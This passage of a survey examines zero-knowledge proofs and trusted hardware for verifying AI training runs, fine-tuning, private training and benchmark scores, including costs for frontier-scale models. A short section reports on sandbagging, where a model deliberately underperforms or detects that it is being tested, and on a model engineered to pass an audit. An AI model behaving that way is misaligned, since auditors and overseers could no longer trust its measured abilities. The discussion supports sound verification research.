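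*zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) moves on to deep networks and checks ReLU's forward and backward passes together. For each number that enters ReLU, the prover commits to its size and a sign bit, which is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. Multiplying the size by the sign bit gives the output, and multiplying the returned gradient by the same bit gives the gradient to pass back. In the example above, −4 has size 4 and sign bit 0, so the output is 4 × 0 = 0 and the gradient is 1 × 0 = 0. For 7, the sign bit is 1, so both the 7 and its gradient of 2 pass through unchanged.

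Because the prover has committed to the inputs and outputs of every ReLU, it can stack similar calculations from many layers and steps and prove them together, rather than proving the layers in order. A commitment to 100 stacked tables of equal size is about 10 times as large as a commitment to one, instead of 100 times. The prover still has to commit to every number from every step, so its total work grows with the length of the run.

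The zkDL system runs on a GPU and took less than a second to prove one training step for an eight-layer network with 10 million weights, using batches of 64 images. A 2023 announcement of the first version by the cryptologists' association IACR gives figures of less than a minute and a proof of under 20 kB per step for a network with 200 million weights.

### Folding many steps into one proof

If a run has a million steps and each has its own proof, the verifier has a million proofs to check. A recursive proof avoids this. *Composition and Recursion*, a textbook chapter, explains the principle: each new proof verifies the previous one and then replaces it. For training, it works like this:

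1. The prover commits to the starting weights, performs the first step, and commits to the new weights. It then makes a proof that the step was correct.
2. It performs the second step. The next proof covers two statements: that this step was correct, and that a verifier would accept the first proof.
3. It discards the first proof and continues in the same way. The proof for step 1,000 covers step 1,000 and the validity of the proof for step 999, which covers the validity of the one before it, and so on back to the start.

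The verifier checks only the last proof, which is no longer than the others. For this to work, the prover has to write the verifier's program as equations and prove that it ran correctly, in addition to proving the training step. This adds computation to every step.

Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues designed Kaizen to reduce this overhead (*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, 2024). It uses sumcheck for the training step and commitments that the prover can combine, which leaves less to verify inside each new proof. They report that Kaizen is 43 times faster than general-purpose recursive proofs and uses at most 1/224 of the memory. After every step, the developer has a valid proof of the whole run so far, so it doesn't have to fix the number of steps in advance.

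Kaizen was tested on VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million weights, using batches of 16 images. The proof was 1.36 MB and took about a tenth of a second to verify, however long the training run. But the prover needed 22 minutes per step. A later comparison in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives about 15 minutes, plus almost four minutes for commitments.

Recursion therefore solves the verifier's problem, but the prover still has to prove every step. The CIFAR-10 runs in the original proof-of-learning paper had 78,000 steps. At 15 minutes per step, proving them one after another would take about 2.2 years, even with only 16 images per step instead of the 128 used in those runs.

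Much of the seemingly enormous gap between Kaizen and zkDL probably comes from the choice of network, although both tested networks with 10 million weights. Kaizen used VGG-11, which applies the same weights to many parts of an image and so does far more arithmetic per weight. Unlike zkDL, Kaizen also has to make its proofs recursive.

### Proving the fine-tuning of a large model

Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) is the obvious place to start with large language models, because it leaves most of the weights alone. For a weight matrix W, the developer trains two thin matrices, B and A, and uses

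W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B and A together contain 65,536, or 256 times fewer. The gradient still has to pass back through the frozen layers to reach B and A, but the prover doesn't have to calculate or prove updates to the frozen weights.

Liao and colleagues built a prover for this, which they later renamed VeriLoRA. They tested it on six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, using one A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. Proving a step took 122 seconds for the smallest model and 249 seconds for the slowest, one of the two 13-billion-parameter models. Verification took 1.9 to 3.7 seconds.

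Xia and colleagues, one of whom also worked on VeriLoRA, say that proving a training step takes about a thousand times as long as running it. The developers' own timings suggest a smaller ratio, at least for the smallest model, where an ordinary step took 0.89 seconds and proving it took about 137 times as long.

That excludes the commitments, which took another 156 to 554 seconds. Including them raises the ratio for the smallest model to about 312. The prover shouldn't have to redo all the commitments at every step, because LoRA doesn't change the base model's weights, so a commitment to them should stay valid for the whole run.

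The prover allocates a total of 2.6 to 3.9 terabytes of memory over a whole step, which fits on one GPU only because it handles the layers one at a time. Memory is still tight. Xia and colleagues found that a 13-billion-parameter configuration failed on a 40 GB GPU but worked on one with 80 GB. They also found that opening the commitments to the fixed weights took nearly the same time for texts of 64 and 2,048 tokens, while the rest of the work grew with the length of the text.

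These figures are for a batch of one example, and real fine-tuning usually uses more. VeriLoRA also produces separate proofs for each step. For 1,000 steps with the slowest model, the prover would need almost three days and the verifier about an hour. Liao and colleagues' protocol proves the forward pass, the backward pass and the update, but not how the developer sampled each batch. A verifier who cares about the data would need to add a proof of the sampling.

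In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) pay more attention to the data. Their system is meant to prove that a released model came from a public starting model, under a declared training program and a committed dataset. The commitments also cover the data's sources, preparation and licences. According to Xia and colleagues, each step takes 17 to 31 seconds to prove on two to four GPUs, verification takes less than 0.2 seconds, and the system can fold the steps into one certificate. Without a reported model size, these figures can't be compared with VeriLoRA's, though they look much better.

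### Proofs of private training

In differentially private training, the developer shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a maximum length, then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients to protect the people in the dataset. If the limit is 1 and an example has the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, the developer reduces it to (0.6, 0.8). Nobody can tell from the finished weights whether the developer followed these steps, and skipping the noise usually gives a more accurate model, so the developer has an incentive to cheat.

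Confidential-DPproof, from 2024, lets a developer prove that it followed a differentially private training procedure. The verifier helps choose the random noise, since a developer choosing it alone could pick values that hardly change anything. The verifier must also stay online while the developer makes the proof, and it cannot pass the proof on to others. In the comparison by Liang and colleagues, the proof took 100 hours for a logistic regression with 41,000 weights.

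A newer system, VeriDP, handles networks with up to 11.2 million weights. Xia and colleagues report that proving takes 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per example on one processor core. Proving one pass through 50,000 images would therefore take between five hours and five days on that core. Small private models look feasible at that speed, but memory is the main obstacle to larger ones.

The table compares the systems that prove steps of training. ZkAudit, which comes up again below, also proves training step by step.

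| System | Weights in the model | Time to prove | Checking the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | About 1,000 | 70 minutes for the run | 27 seconds, under 350 MB |
| Sun and colleagues (zkDL) | 10 million | Under 1 second per step | Under 20 kB per step in the first version |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues (Kaizen) | 10 million | 22 minutes per step | 0.1 seconds and 1.36 MB for the run |
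| ZkAudit | 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes per step | 0.006 seconds and 9 kB per step |
| Liao and colleagues (VeriLoRA) | 3–13 billion, mostly frozen | 2–4 minutes per step | 1.9–3.7 seconds per step |
| Confidential-DPproof | 41,000 | 100 hours | Verifier online for 100 hours |
| VeriDP | Up to 11.2 million | 0.34–8.5 seconds per example | Not comparable |

### An honest run with a chosen seed

A proof of every training step can still leave the developer some room to manipulate the model. Tan, Gascón and colleagues pointed out in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (2025) that the developer can train many models with different random seeds, keep the one it likes best, and give a valid proof of only that run.

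Researchers trained 1,000 models that differed only in their seed and compared them with a reference model. By choosing among the seeds, a developer could reverse up to 13.4% of the reference model's confident predictions, defined as those with a probability of at least 55%. Some of these were probably close calls.

The verifier could choose the seed instead, but then the developer would have to involve the verifier before training, and perhaps train again for each new verifier. The developer could also calculate the seed from the data, as in the protocol by Choi and colleagues, but the 32-bit number in their formula still lets the developer choose from about four billion seeds. A zero-knowledge version would also have to prove that the developer hashed the committed data correctly, which adds a lot of work.

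### Proving that a model is close to the best one

Tan and colleagues avoid the issue by proving that the model is close to the one that best fits the committed data, regardless of how the developer trained it. They call this property optimum vicinity.

This works for models whose error, plotted against the weights, forms a single bowl. At the bottom of the bowl, the gradient is zero. If the bowl is steep enough everywhere, a small gradient means that the bottom is nearby. Many developers already add a penalty of (λ/2) × ‖w‖² to the error to keep the weights w small, and this guarantees a minimum steepness. If w* is the best possible set of weights, then

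‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖gradient at w‖ / λ

Suppose a model has one weight, its error is ½(w − 3)², and λ is 0.5. With the penalty, the gradient is 1.5w − 3, so the best weight is 2. If the developer stops training at 2.01, the gradient is 0.015, and the formula puts the weight at most 0.015 / 0.5 = 0.03 from the best one. The true distance is 0.01, so the limit is correct but loose. The verifier can use this limit without knowing the best weight.

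For logistic regression, this also limits how far the predictions can be from those of the best weights. If an input has length 1 and the weights are within 0.03 of the best ones, the predicted probability can differ by at most 0.25 × 0.03, or less than one percentage point. A developer therefore gains almost nothing by choosing a convenient seed.

The prover calculates one gradient over the whole dataset, however many steps training took. It also tracks an upper and a lower limit for each rounded number, so rounding can make the proved distance larger than the real one but never smaller. In tests on five datasets, the calculation to be proved was smaller than in a proof of the whole run, by up to 246 times when both were written as operations on bits and up to 5 times when both were written in field arithmetic.

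Tan and colleagues tested two simple kinds of classifier, logistic regression and support vector machines. They mention that some neural networks can also be trained by solving a convex problem, whose loss is shaped like a single bowl. Ordinary deep networks, however, have many good solutions, and a small gradient doesn't show that a network is near the best of them. Developers of large language models also normally stop training well before the gradient reaches zero. So this method is unlikely to help with frontier models in its present form.

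### Proving what a finished language model can do

Liang and colleagues apply a similar idea to language models, but measure the model's error on chosen text instead of its distance from an optimum. The order of events matters:

1. The auditor chooses what to measure, such as the loss on the next token, and the range of values it will accept.
2. The developer fixes the equations for the calculation and commits to the weights.
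3. The auditor chooses the text and sends it to the developer.
4. The developer runs the model on the text and proves the resulting value.

If the developer saw the text before committing to the weights, it could train the model on that text and get a flattering result. It can't do this after committing, because the weights are then fixed.

The developer proves that v = L(f_θ(S)), where S is the text, θ the committed weights, f the model and L the measure. This statement involves one forward pass and no backward pass, optimiser or training data, so checking a model trained for a million steps takes no more computation than checking one of the same size trained for a thousand.

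Liang and colleagues estimate that, for a 512-token text on an A100 GPU, the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The verifier needs less than half a second. For the smaller models, the proof is about 17 to 20 MB. Committing to the weights takes a little over two minutes per billion parameters, or roughly half an hour for the largest model, but the developer does this only once.

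These estimates add up separate measurements for each type of operation, made on synthetic data of the right dimensions. Some of the figures for non-linear functions are interpolated. The estimates cover only the main operations and exclude the time for committing to each audit's intermediate values, so a complete proof for a real model would take longer. They are still useful as a rough guide.

The auditor can change the measure without changing the rest of the proof. For example, the auditor could compare the loss on texts about two groups of people to test for bias, or measure the loss on one passage. An unusually low loss would suggest that the model had memorised the passage.

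Proving losses in zero knowledge could make the memorisation test by Choi and colleagues possible without revealing any weights. The developer would commit to its checkpoints during training and later prove their losses on sampled passages. The auditor would still see those passages. For the GPT-2 run in that study, a 1% sample contains about 88 million tokens. At the estimated 16 seconds per 512 tokens for a model of that size, proving the losses before and after training on each passage would take about two months on one GPU. That is slow, but feasible for a developer with many GPUs.

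Despite the name "proof of training", a proof of low loss on its own establishes only a test result, not how the developer obtained the weights. Someone with a stolen model could produce the same proof, as could a developer that had trained on forbidden data. Liang and colleagues themselves warn against treating it as evidence of a model's origin.

### Which claims the proofs support

None of the systems that only check the finished model supports a claim about the amount of computation:

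| System | Amount of computation | Procedure and data | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | For the proved run | Yes | No |
| Sun and colleagues (zkDL) | For the proved steps | Yes, for those steps | No |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues (Kaizen) | For the proved run | Yes | No |
| Liao and colleagues (VeriLoRA) | For the proved steps | The updates, but not the choice of data | No |
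| Akgül and colleagues | For the fine-tuning | Yes, for the fine-tuning | No |
| Confidential-DPproof and VeriDP | Not their purpose | That the developer shortened gradients and added noise | No |
| Tan and colleagues | No | That the model fits the committed data, for simple models | No |
| Liang and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| ZkAudit | For the proved run | Yes | Yes, in later audits |

ZkAudit supports all three kinds of claim because it works in two stages. The developer first proves that the committed weights resulted from training on the committed data. Auditors can then ask the developer to prove the value of any function of the data and weights, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains. The function could count how often a certain phrase appears in the dataset or measure the model's accuracy. The first stage is still the slow one, taking more than five minutes per step for a network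 with 3.5 million weights.

Even when a proof system supports a claim about how much computation was used, the claim covers only the run that the developer chose to prove. If the developer trained with 1,000 seeds and discarded 999 of the models, the total computation would be about 1,000 times the proved amount, and the proof would still be valid.

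## Can a developer prove a test result for a model it keeps private?

A developer can prove a test result without revealing the model's weights, as long as a computer can grade the answers. Peng and colleagues call this verifiable testing. Proving a test result takes far less work than proving a training run, because the model only has to answer the questions.

### What the proof states

Suppose a test has n questions, x₁ to xₙ, with an answer key, k₁ to kₙ. The developer proves that it knows weights W for which all of these are true:

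- H(W) = c
- yᵢ = P(W, xᵢ, rᵢ) for every question i
- s = (G(y₁, k₁) + … + G(yₙ, kₙ)) / n

Here c is the published commitment to the weights. P is the procedure, which includes the prompt, any worked examples, the length limit and the rule for picking each token. The rᵢ are the random numbers that P uses. G is the grading rule, which gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s is the score. The formula means that the model committed to in c, when given these questions under P, produced answers that G scores at s.

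The weights stay secret and the rest can be public. But a developer that could choose any of the other parts late enough could use it to improve its score, so the order matters:

1. The auditor and the developer agree on P and G. The auditor publishes a hash of the questions and answer key, so that it can't change them later to suit or harm a particular model.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
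3. The auditor reveals the questions and a random seed, which fixes every rᵢ.
4. The developer runs the model and proves the score.

If the developer picked the seed itself, it could run the test a hundred times and prove only the luckiest attempt. To prove a model's loss, Liang and colleagues also have the developer commit before it sees the text.

The test data can also stay private. OpenAI, for example, could commit to the private code on which it measured the perplexity of its 13 models, then prove each figure. Outsiders would learn that all 13 models were tested on the same code, but not whether that code made a good test. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) points out that a score on a secret test means nothing by itself, though comparing scores can show that one model did better than another.

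### Checking that the deployed model is the tested one

A provider could prove a high score for one model and then serve its customers a cheaper one. To rule this out, the provider can attach a proof to a reply that the model with commitment c produced it from the customer's prompt. The customer then checks that c matches the commitment in the published test result.

Proving every reply would be slow and expensive. South and colleagues suggest sending the reply immediately and proving it later, or only when a customer demands it. If a provider used a cheaper model for a tenth of its replies, 44 random challenges would have about a 99% chance of catching at least one of them. This works only if the provider can't tell in advance which replies customers will challenge. The provider also has to record the random numbers behind each reply and allow for rounding, or a reply from the correct model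 could fail the check.

A successful challenge covers only one reply. It wouldn't reveal a provider that swapped the model for a single customer who never challenged anything.

### The first proofs of test results

South and colleagues built their system on ezkl, a tool that converts a model from a standard file format into equations and produces short proofs. They tested the system on several kinds of model. The proving key in the table is a file of precomputed data that the prover needs for each model.

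| Model | Parameters | Time to prove one output | Time to verify | Size of proof | Size of proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network | 3,600 | 0.3 seconds | 0.02 seconds | 21 kB | 14 MB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 15 kB | 390 MB |
| LSTM (an older kind of language model) | 29,000 | 35 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 41 kB | 4.1 GB |
| Part of an image generator | 1.07 million | 142 seconds | 0.4 seconds | 1.9 MB | 16 GB |
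| nanoGPT (a small version of GPT-2) | 250,000 | 46 minutes | 2.7 seconds | 0.7 MB | 219 GB |

For the language models, each output is one token. At 46 minutes per token, proving a 100-token answer from nanoGPT would take more than three days on one machine, although several machines could share the work. Memory was an even tighter limit, because the prover has to hold the key.

The developer also has to decide how much to reveal. It can publish the proofs for all the questions as a bundle, and anyone can then calculate the score. But the bundle contains the model's answers, which a competitor could use to train a copy. Or it can make one more proof, which checks all the others and reveals only the score. This hides things that an auditor might want to see. South and colleagues give the example of a facial recognition system with good overall accuracy that does much better on white and male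 faces. An auditor could discover this from the individual answers but not from the overall score.

Later provers removed most of these limits by checking a whole text in one pass. The largest model used in a proof has grown from about a million parameters in these tests to 400 billion.

### What it costs to prove a benchmark

zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one 2,048-token pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, proving the results of a 1,000-question test would take about 9.3 days on one GPU, if each question and its answer total 2,048 tokens. That estimate may be optimistic, because when Xia and colleagues ran a public version of zkLLM on one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, their timing implied about 25 minutes per pass, or nearly 18 days for the test.

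The 2026 provers are much faster. noze reports that Attestable's prover handled 53 tokens per second on one long text and 77 on a batch of four shorter ones, which are closer to the length of these questions. FlashProve reached 110. If those speeds hold for this test, the times on one GPU are:

| Prover | Model | All 1,000 questions | 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 9.3 days | 22 hours |
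| Attestable, one long text | 31 billion | 10.7 hours | 64 minutes |
| Attestable, batch of four | 31 billion | 7.4 hours | 44 minutes |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, 17 billion active | 5.2 hours | 31 minutes |

FlashProve's row applies to multiple-choice tests, since by default it checks only one token.

The last column shows what sampling could save. The developer commits to all 1,000 answers and publishes them, and the auditor grades them. Then a random draw picks 100 answers, and the developer proves that the committed model produced them. If the developer had faked 5% of the answers, it would escape detection with a probability of 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

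A developer that fakes fewer answers is less likely to be caught. One that faked 1% of them would escape detection about 37% of the time, but this could raise its score by at most one percentage point. An auditor can therefore choose the sample size according to how much exaggeration would matter.

The developer also has to run the test on the integer version of the model that the prover uses, or some of its honest answers will look faked.

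A large developer can easily afford a few GPU-hours, but no frontier developer seems to have published a zero-knowledge proof of a test score. Attestable wants to sell its technology to the major AI labs, according to CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*, but the article names no lab as a customer.

### Keeping the questions secret as well

With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer runs the test on its own model, so it has to see the questions. It can't change the committed weights, but it can train its next model on those questions. An auditor who wants to reuse a test therefore needs another method.

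*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes running the test inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The developer sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted questions and grading program. The TEE decrypts them, runs the test and releases a single result, with a signed statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, questions and grading program. A public log stores the statement.

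Customers can then use the model through another TEE, which loads it only if its hash matches the one in the log. Each reply comes with a signed statement linking the prompt, the reply, the model and the test result. A customer who gets a harmful reply could show the statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's cloud, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Amazon's TEEs had no GPU, so the team compressed the weights to 4 bits and ran the model on an ordinary processor. It ran at 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. At that speed, the 1,000-question test above would take almost 13 days, which is longer than zkLLM's estimated time for a full proof.

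Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the TEE, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the GPU. The protection only about doubled the cost, and most of the rest came from not using a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version with protected GPUs to cost about five times as much as normal. In the more recent measurements, protection slowed a single GPU by at most 39%, which suggests the cost could be much lower.

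Their design also lets a developer test a compressed model and deploy the full one, with a signed statement that the compressed model was made from the full one. This helps when the full model doesn't fit in the TEE, but the two can behave differently. The compressed Llama scored 51.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while the full version scored 58.9%.

### The first use by a frontier developer

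External testers have usually had to send their questions to the developer and trust it not to keep them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements protect the testers' secrets especially poorly.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot in which neither side saw the other's secrets. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write that Google had previously relied on contracts and a policy of not logging the test prompts. In the pilot, outside testers ran Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, in a protected environment on Google's cloud. The evaluation organisation AVERI used unpublished prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own prompts. *Double Blind Evals* (2026),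 the technical report, says that the AILuminate test ran on a protected H100 GPU.

The non-profit OpenMined supplied the software that let each side approve and run the other's code. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or the replies. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an earlier trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute that used only GPT-2, an old public model, and part of a public biology dataset. NIST, the US standards agency, also plans to use OpenMined's software for evaluations.

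The pilot is good evidence that a large developer can take part in such a test with a commercial model. It is weaker evidence about how to check a developer that might cheat, because the protected machine was in Google's own cloud. The testers had to trust Google not to attack the hardware physically, which current TEEs aren't designed to withstand. The pilot was also designed to keep each side's secrets from the other rather than to convince the public. An outsider checking the score would need a signed statement like the ones in Schnabl and colleagues' log.

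### Why current tests are harder to prove

The sums above assume short answers that a simple program can grade. Developers now report many scores that don't fit this description.

Models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and the proof has to cover all of them because each token depends on the earlier ones. At 53 tokens per second, Attestable's prover would need about 3.5 days for 1,000 questions if each took 16,000 tokens. The prover can't handle texts longer than that, although Gemma 4 31B, the model used in its tests, can handle texts 16 times as long.

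Repeated attempts multiply the time needed for the proof. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) reports a physics score as pass@8, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeds. With eight attempts of 16,000 tokens at each question, the proof would take about four weeks on one GPU. The auditor also needs to know that the developer ran only eight attempts per question. A model that solves a problem one time in ten has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts, and a nearly 100% chance in 80. If the auditor's seed fixes the random numbers for exactly eight attempts, the developer can't run extra ones and pick the best.

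When a model uses tools, some of the computation happens outside the neural network. In Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026), one programming score is an average of five runs with an internal version of Antigravity, the company's software for coding agents. This software controls which tools the model can use and what it sees after each action, so it is part of the procedure P and can strongly affect the score. A proof would have to cover it, along with any code that the model ran. A zkVM, a virtual machine that runs a program and outputs a zero-knowledge proof that it ran correctly, could do this in principle, but would require considerable extra computation. If the model searched the web, the developer would also need a trustworthy record of what each site returned. A TEE handles most of this more easily because it can run the agent software like any other program.

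Proving the grading can be just as difficult. Google used Gemini to judge the answers in the physics test and a chemistry test. To prove such a score, the developer would also have to commit to the judge and prove every verdict, which could double the work. Human judgment can't be written as equations. Human graders could sign their grades, and a proof could then show that the score follows from the signed grades, but the verifier would still have to trust the graders. The simplest solution is often for the developer to publish the answers and prove only that the model produced them, so that anyone can grade them again.

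### When a correct score is misleading

Suppose a model can solve 60% of the questions in a 1,000-question benchmark without having seen them, but it saw 200 of them in training and remembers the answers. It will score (800 × 0.6 + 200) / 1,000 = 68%. The developer can prove this score honestly, although the model would get only about 60% on new questions. The model that Luck and colleagues engineered to pass an auditor's test is a more extreme case.

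An auditor can close this gap by writing new questions and keeping them secret until the developer has committed to the weights. With a zero-knowledge proof, each set of questions is safe to use only once. With a TEE, the auditor can reuse them if the hardware keeps them secret. The developer can still train on thousands of similar questions, but then the model has at least learned to answer that type of question.

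The procedure can change the score as much as the training data can. Schnabl and colleagues list several MMLU scores for Llama-3.1-8B or its compressed version:

| Version | Procedure | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed, in the TEE | No worked examples | 51.4% |
| Compressed, in the TEE | Same, but leaving out replies the grading program couldn't read | 57.4% |
| Full | No worked examples | 58.9% |
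| Full | Five worked examples | 66.7% |

A developer could prove the score from whichever test procedure gave its model the best result, then compare it with a rival's score from a stricter procedure. The auditor can prevent this by fixing the prompt and the grading rule for everyone before the test. The auditor should also limit how many models each developer may enter, or a developer could enter 20 versions and publish only the best result.

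A weak attempt is much harder to rule out. A test score shows what a model can achieve under the procedure used, but a model that scores 20% might do much better with a different prompt, more time or better tools. For most tests, developers want high scores and so have good reason to find the best procedure. But when a test measures whether a model can help to build a weapon, the developer may prefer a low score, and a proof of that score is little evidence of what the model could do for someone who tried harder.

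The model might also underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, either because the developer trained it to or because it detects that it is being tested. *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* (UK AI Security Institute, 2025) compared ten ways of detecting this. A proof of the score can't rule out sandbagging, because it shows only that the computer calculated the answers correctly from the committed weights, and those weights may produce wrong answers by design.

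An auditor who chooses the procedure can make a weak attempt less likely by using many prompts, allowing tools and giving the model more tries. It could also fine-tune the model on similar tasks to bring out abilities that prompts alone don't reveal. Schnabl and colleagues note that the step that compresses the model inside a TEE could include fine-tuning, so an auditor might be able to do this without seeing the weights. These methods can raise the score the model is known to reach, but they can't establish the highest score it could reach.

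## How far is frontier-scale training from being provable?

Proving every step of a frontier training run would cost far more than anyone could pay. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) cites an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving a training run costs about 500,000 times as much as the training itself. At that rate, the proof for a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion, over a third of the world's annual economic output.

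Other figures are lower, but none of them makes a full proof affordable:

| Proving overhead | Where the figure comes from | Cost of proving a $100 million run |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | Estimate for training, Baker and colleagues | $50 trillion |
| 5,000–11,100 | One fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model, measured by Xia and colleagues | $500 billion–$1.1 trillion |
| 1,000 | Rough figure for the same kind of step, also from Xia and colleagues | $100 billion |
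| 72 | FlashProve, running a finished model | $7.2 billion |

These estimates assume that an hour of proving costs as much as an hour of training, that an overhead measured on a small job also applies to a huge one, and that the developer proves everything. The figure in the last row is probably too low for training, which is harder to prove.

The second row may be too high. Xia and colleagues ran the VeriLoRA prover themselves, and their largest ratio implies that an ordinary training step took about 0.023 seconds. Even at its advertised top speed, an A100 chip would need about four times as long for the forward pass alone, so the proving and training times may not cover the same work.

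Time is a problem too. With an overhead of 1,000, the chips that performed a 90-day run would need almost 250 years to prove it.

Faster provers alone can't make it practical to prove a whole frontier-scale training run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think developers will accept an extra cost of only a few percent, but even a prover as fast as the training would double the cost. The developer therefore has to prove much less than the whole run. Liang and colleagues, who call proving the training process "prohibitively slow", prove only what the finished model can do. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to check only a small random sample of the training.

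### A proof of randomly chosen numbers

Their plan covers pretraining, the first and longest stage, for dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It works like this:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that commits it to the training recipe, the dataset and the starting weights. The recipe lists every operation in a training step, the number formats, the order of additions, and how the machines exchange data. It stays private. The auditor then picks random examples from the dataset, and the developer proves one complete training step on them, to show that the recipe describes a computation it can really perform.
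2. During training, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step. The developer publishes the Merkle roots in a chain, so that it can't change an earlier one later.
3. A separate device hashes the traffic between the machines.
4. After training, the auditor signs the end of the chain, which freezes the record. Only then does it reveal a random seed that it committed to before training began. The seed decides which steps, layers and individual numbers the developer has to prove.
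5. For each chosen step, the developer loads the saved weights, repeats the step on its own GPUs, and passes the results to a zkVM. The program in the zkVM compares the chosen numbers with the published roots, recalculates them, and outputs a proof that they were correct.

The record of traffic between machines prevents a developer from inventing a consistent set of values for a run that never happened, because many of those values must also appear in messages the machines actually sent. Without the record, the developer would produce all of the evidence itself, as forgers of proof-of-learning logs do.

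The auditor never sees the weights, data or recipe. It can tell how many layers the model has and roughly how big it is.

### Checking the arithmetic that the GPU performed

Most earlier provers check an integer copy of the model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to check the floating-point results because they aim to show what the chips did.

This rules out the most efficient checks. The two sides of Freivalds' check add their numbers in different orders, so floating-point rounding could make it reject honest work.

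The zkVM instead recalculates entries of the product, doing the arithmetic in the same order as the GPU. It splits each number into its sign, exponent and digits, and uses about 90 equations to check each multiplication and the addition that goes with it, including the rounding. One entry of a large product in Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, takes 16,384 multiplications, or about 1.5 million equations. The product has almost 34 million entries for a 2,048-token text, so checking all of them would take about 50 trillion equations. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues check 4,605 random entries, which takes about 7 billion equations.

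Attention is harder to check because the fastest software never stores its intermediate values. The zkVM has to recalculate each chosen output from earlier values, so the plan checks only 500 outputs. If 1% of the outputs were changed, this check would miss the change about 0.7% of the time.

An approximate version of sumcheck might eventually replace this entry-by-entry work. Training in integers would help even more, because the order of addition doesn't affect an integer sum, so Freivalds' check would work again. But no frontier developer currently pretrains a model entirely in 8-bit integers, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues.

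### The price, and what it buys

For a $100 million run of Llama 3.1 405B, they estimate:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Making every step exactly repeatable | $1.6–8.2 million |
| Hashing intermediate values | $0.5–1.5 million |
| Storing the weights from the last 100 steps (81 terabytes) | About $50,000 a year |
| Proving the sampled parts | About $326,000 |
| Total | About $2–10 million, or 2–10% |

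The developer can fold the proofs into a single file of about 200 kilobytes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, or by mid-2029. They think chips designed for verification would take six to ten years.

The $326,000 would pay for 10,000 checks of one operation ($12 each), 500 checks of one layer's forward or backward pass ($60), 100 checks of six layers in a row ($360), and ten checks of a full step ($14,000).

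However, a "full step" in this estimate covers only 2,048 tokens. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, which corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens at the usual six operations per weight per token, so training on 2,048 of them cost a little over one cent. Proving that step would cost $14,000, roughly a million times as much, even though the proof samples only some of the entries.

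Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' plan is practical because the developer proves almost none of the run. Per token, their prover needs at least as much computation as Baker and colleagues assumed. They describe their overhead as about five orders of magnitude below Baker and colleagues' estimate, but that compares the extra computation during training with the computation needed to produce a proof.

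Assuming the run has 100,000 steps, an average step contains about 156 million tokens, or 76,000 pieces of 2,048 tokens each. To check a real step, an auditor must either sample a few of these pieces or add up gradients over far more tokens.

The 81 terabytes of storage hold the weights from only the last 100 steps. To let an auditor choose from all 100,000 steps at the end, the developer would have to keep 81 petabytes, at a cost of about $50 million a year at the same price. The developer could instead save occasional checkpoints and replay the steps between them exactly, or the auditor could check each group of 100 steps before the developer deletes the weights.

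### Paying for exact repetition

Making training exactly repeatable is the largest cost in the plan, and the estimate comes from a much smaller model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues trained Llama 7B on eight H100 GPUs with and without deterministic settings:

| Length of each text | Slowdown from deterministic training |
|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 1.6% |
| 4,096 tokens | 3.9% |
| 8,192 tokens | 8.2% |

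Nearly all of the slowdown came from the backward pass through attention, which became 23% to 82% slower. Longer texts make this worse, so 8.2% may underestimate the slowdown for a developer training on texts much longer than 8,192 tokens. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want new attention software that keeps this part of the slowdown under 5%.

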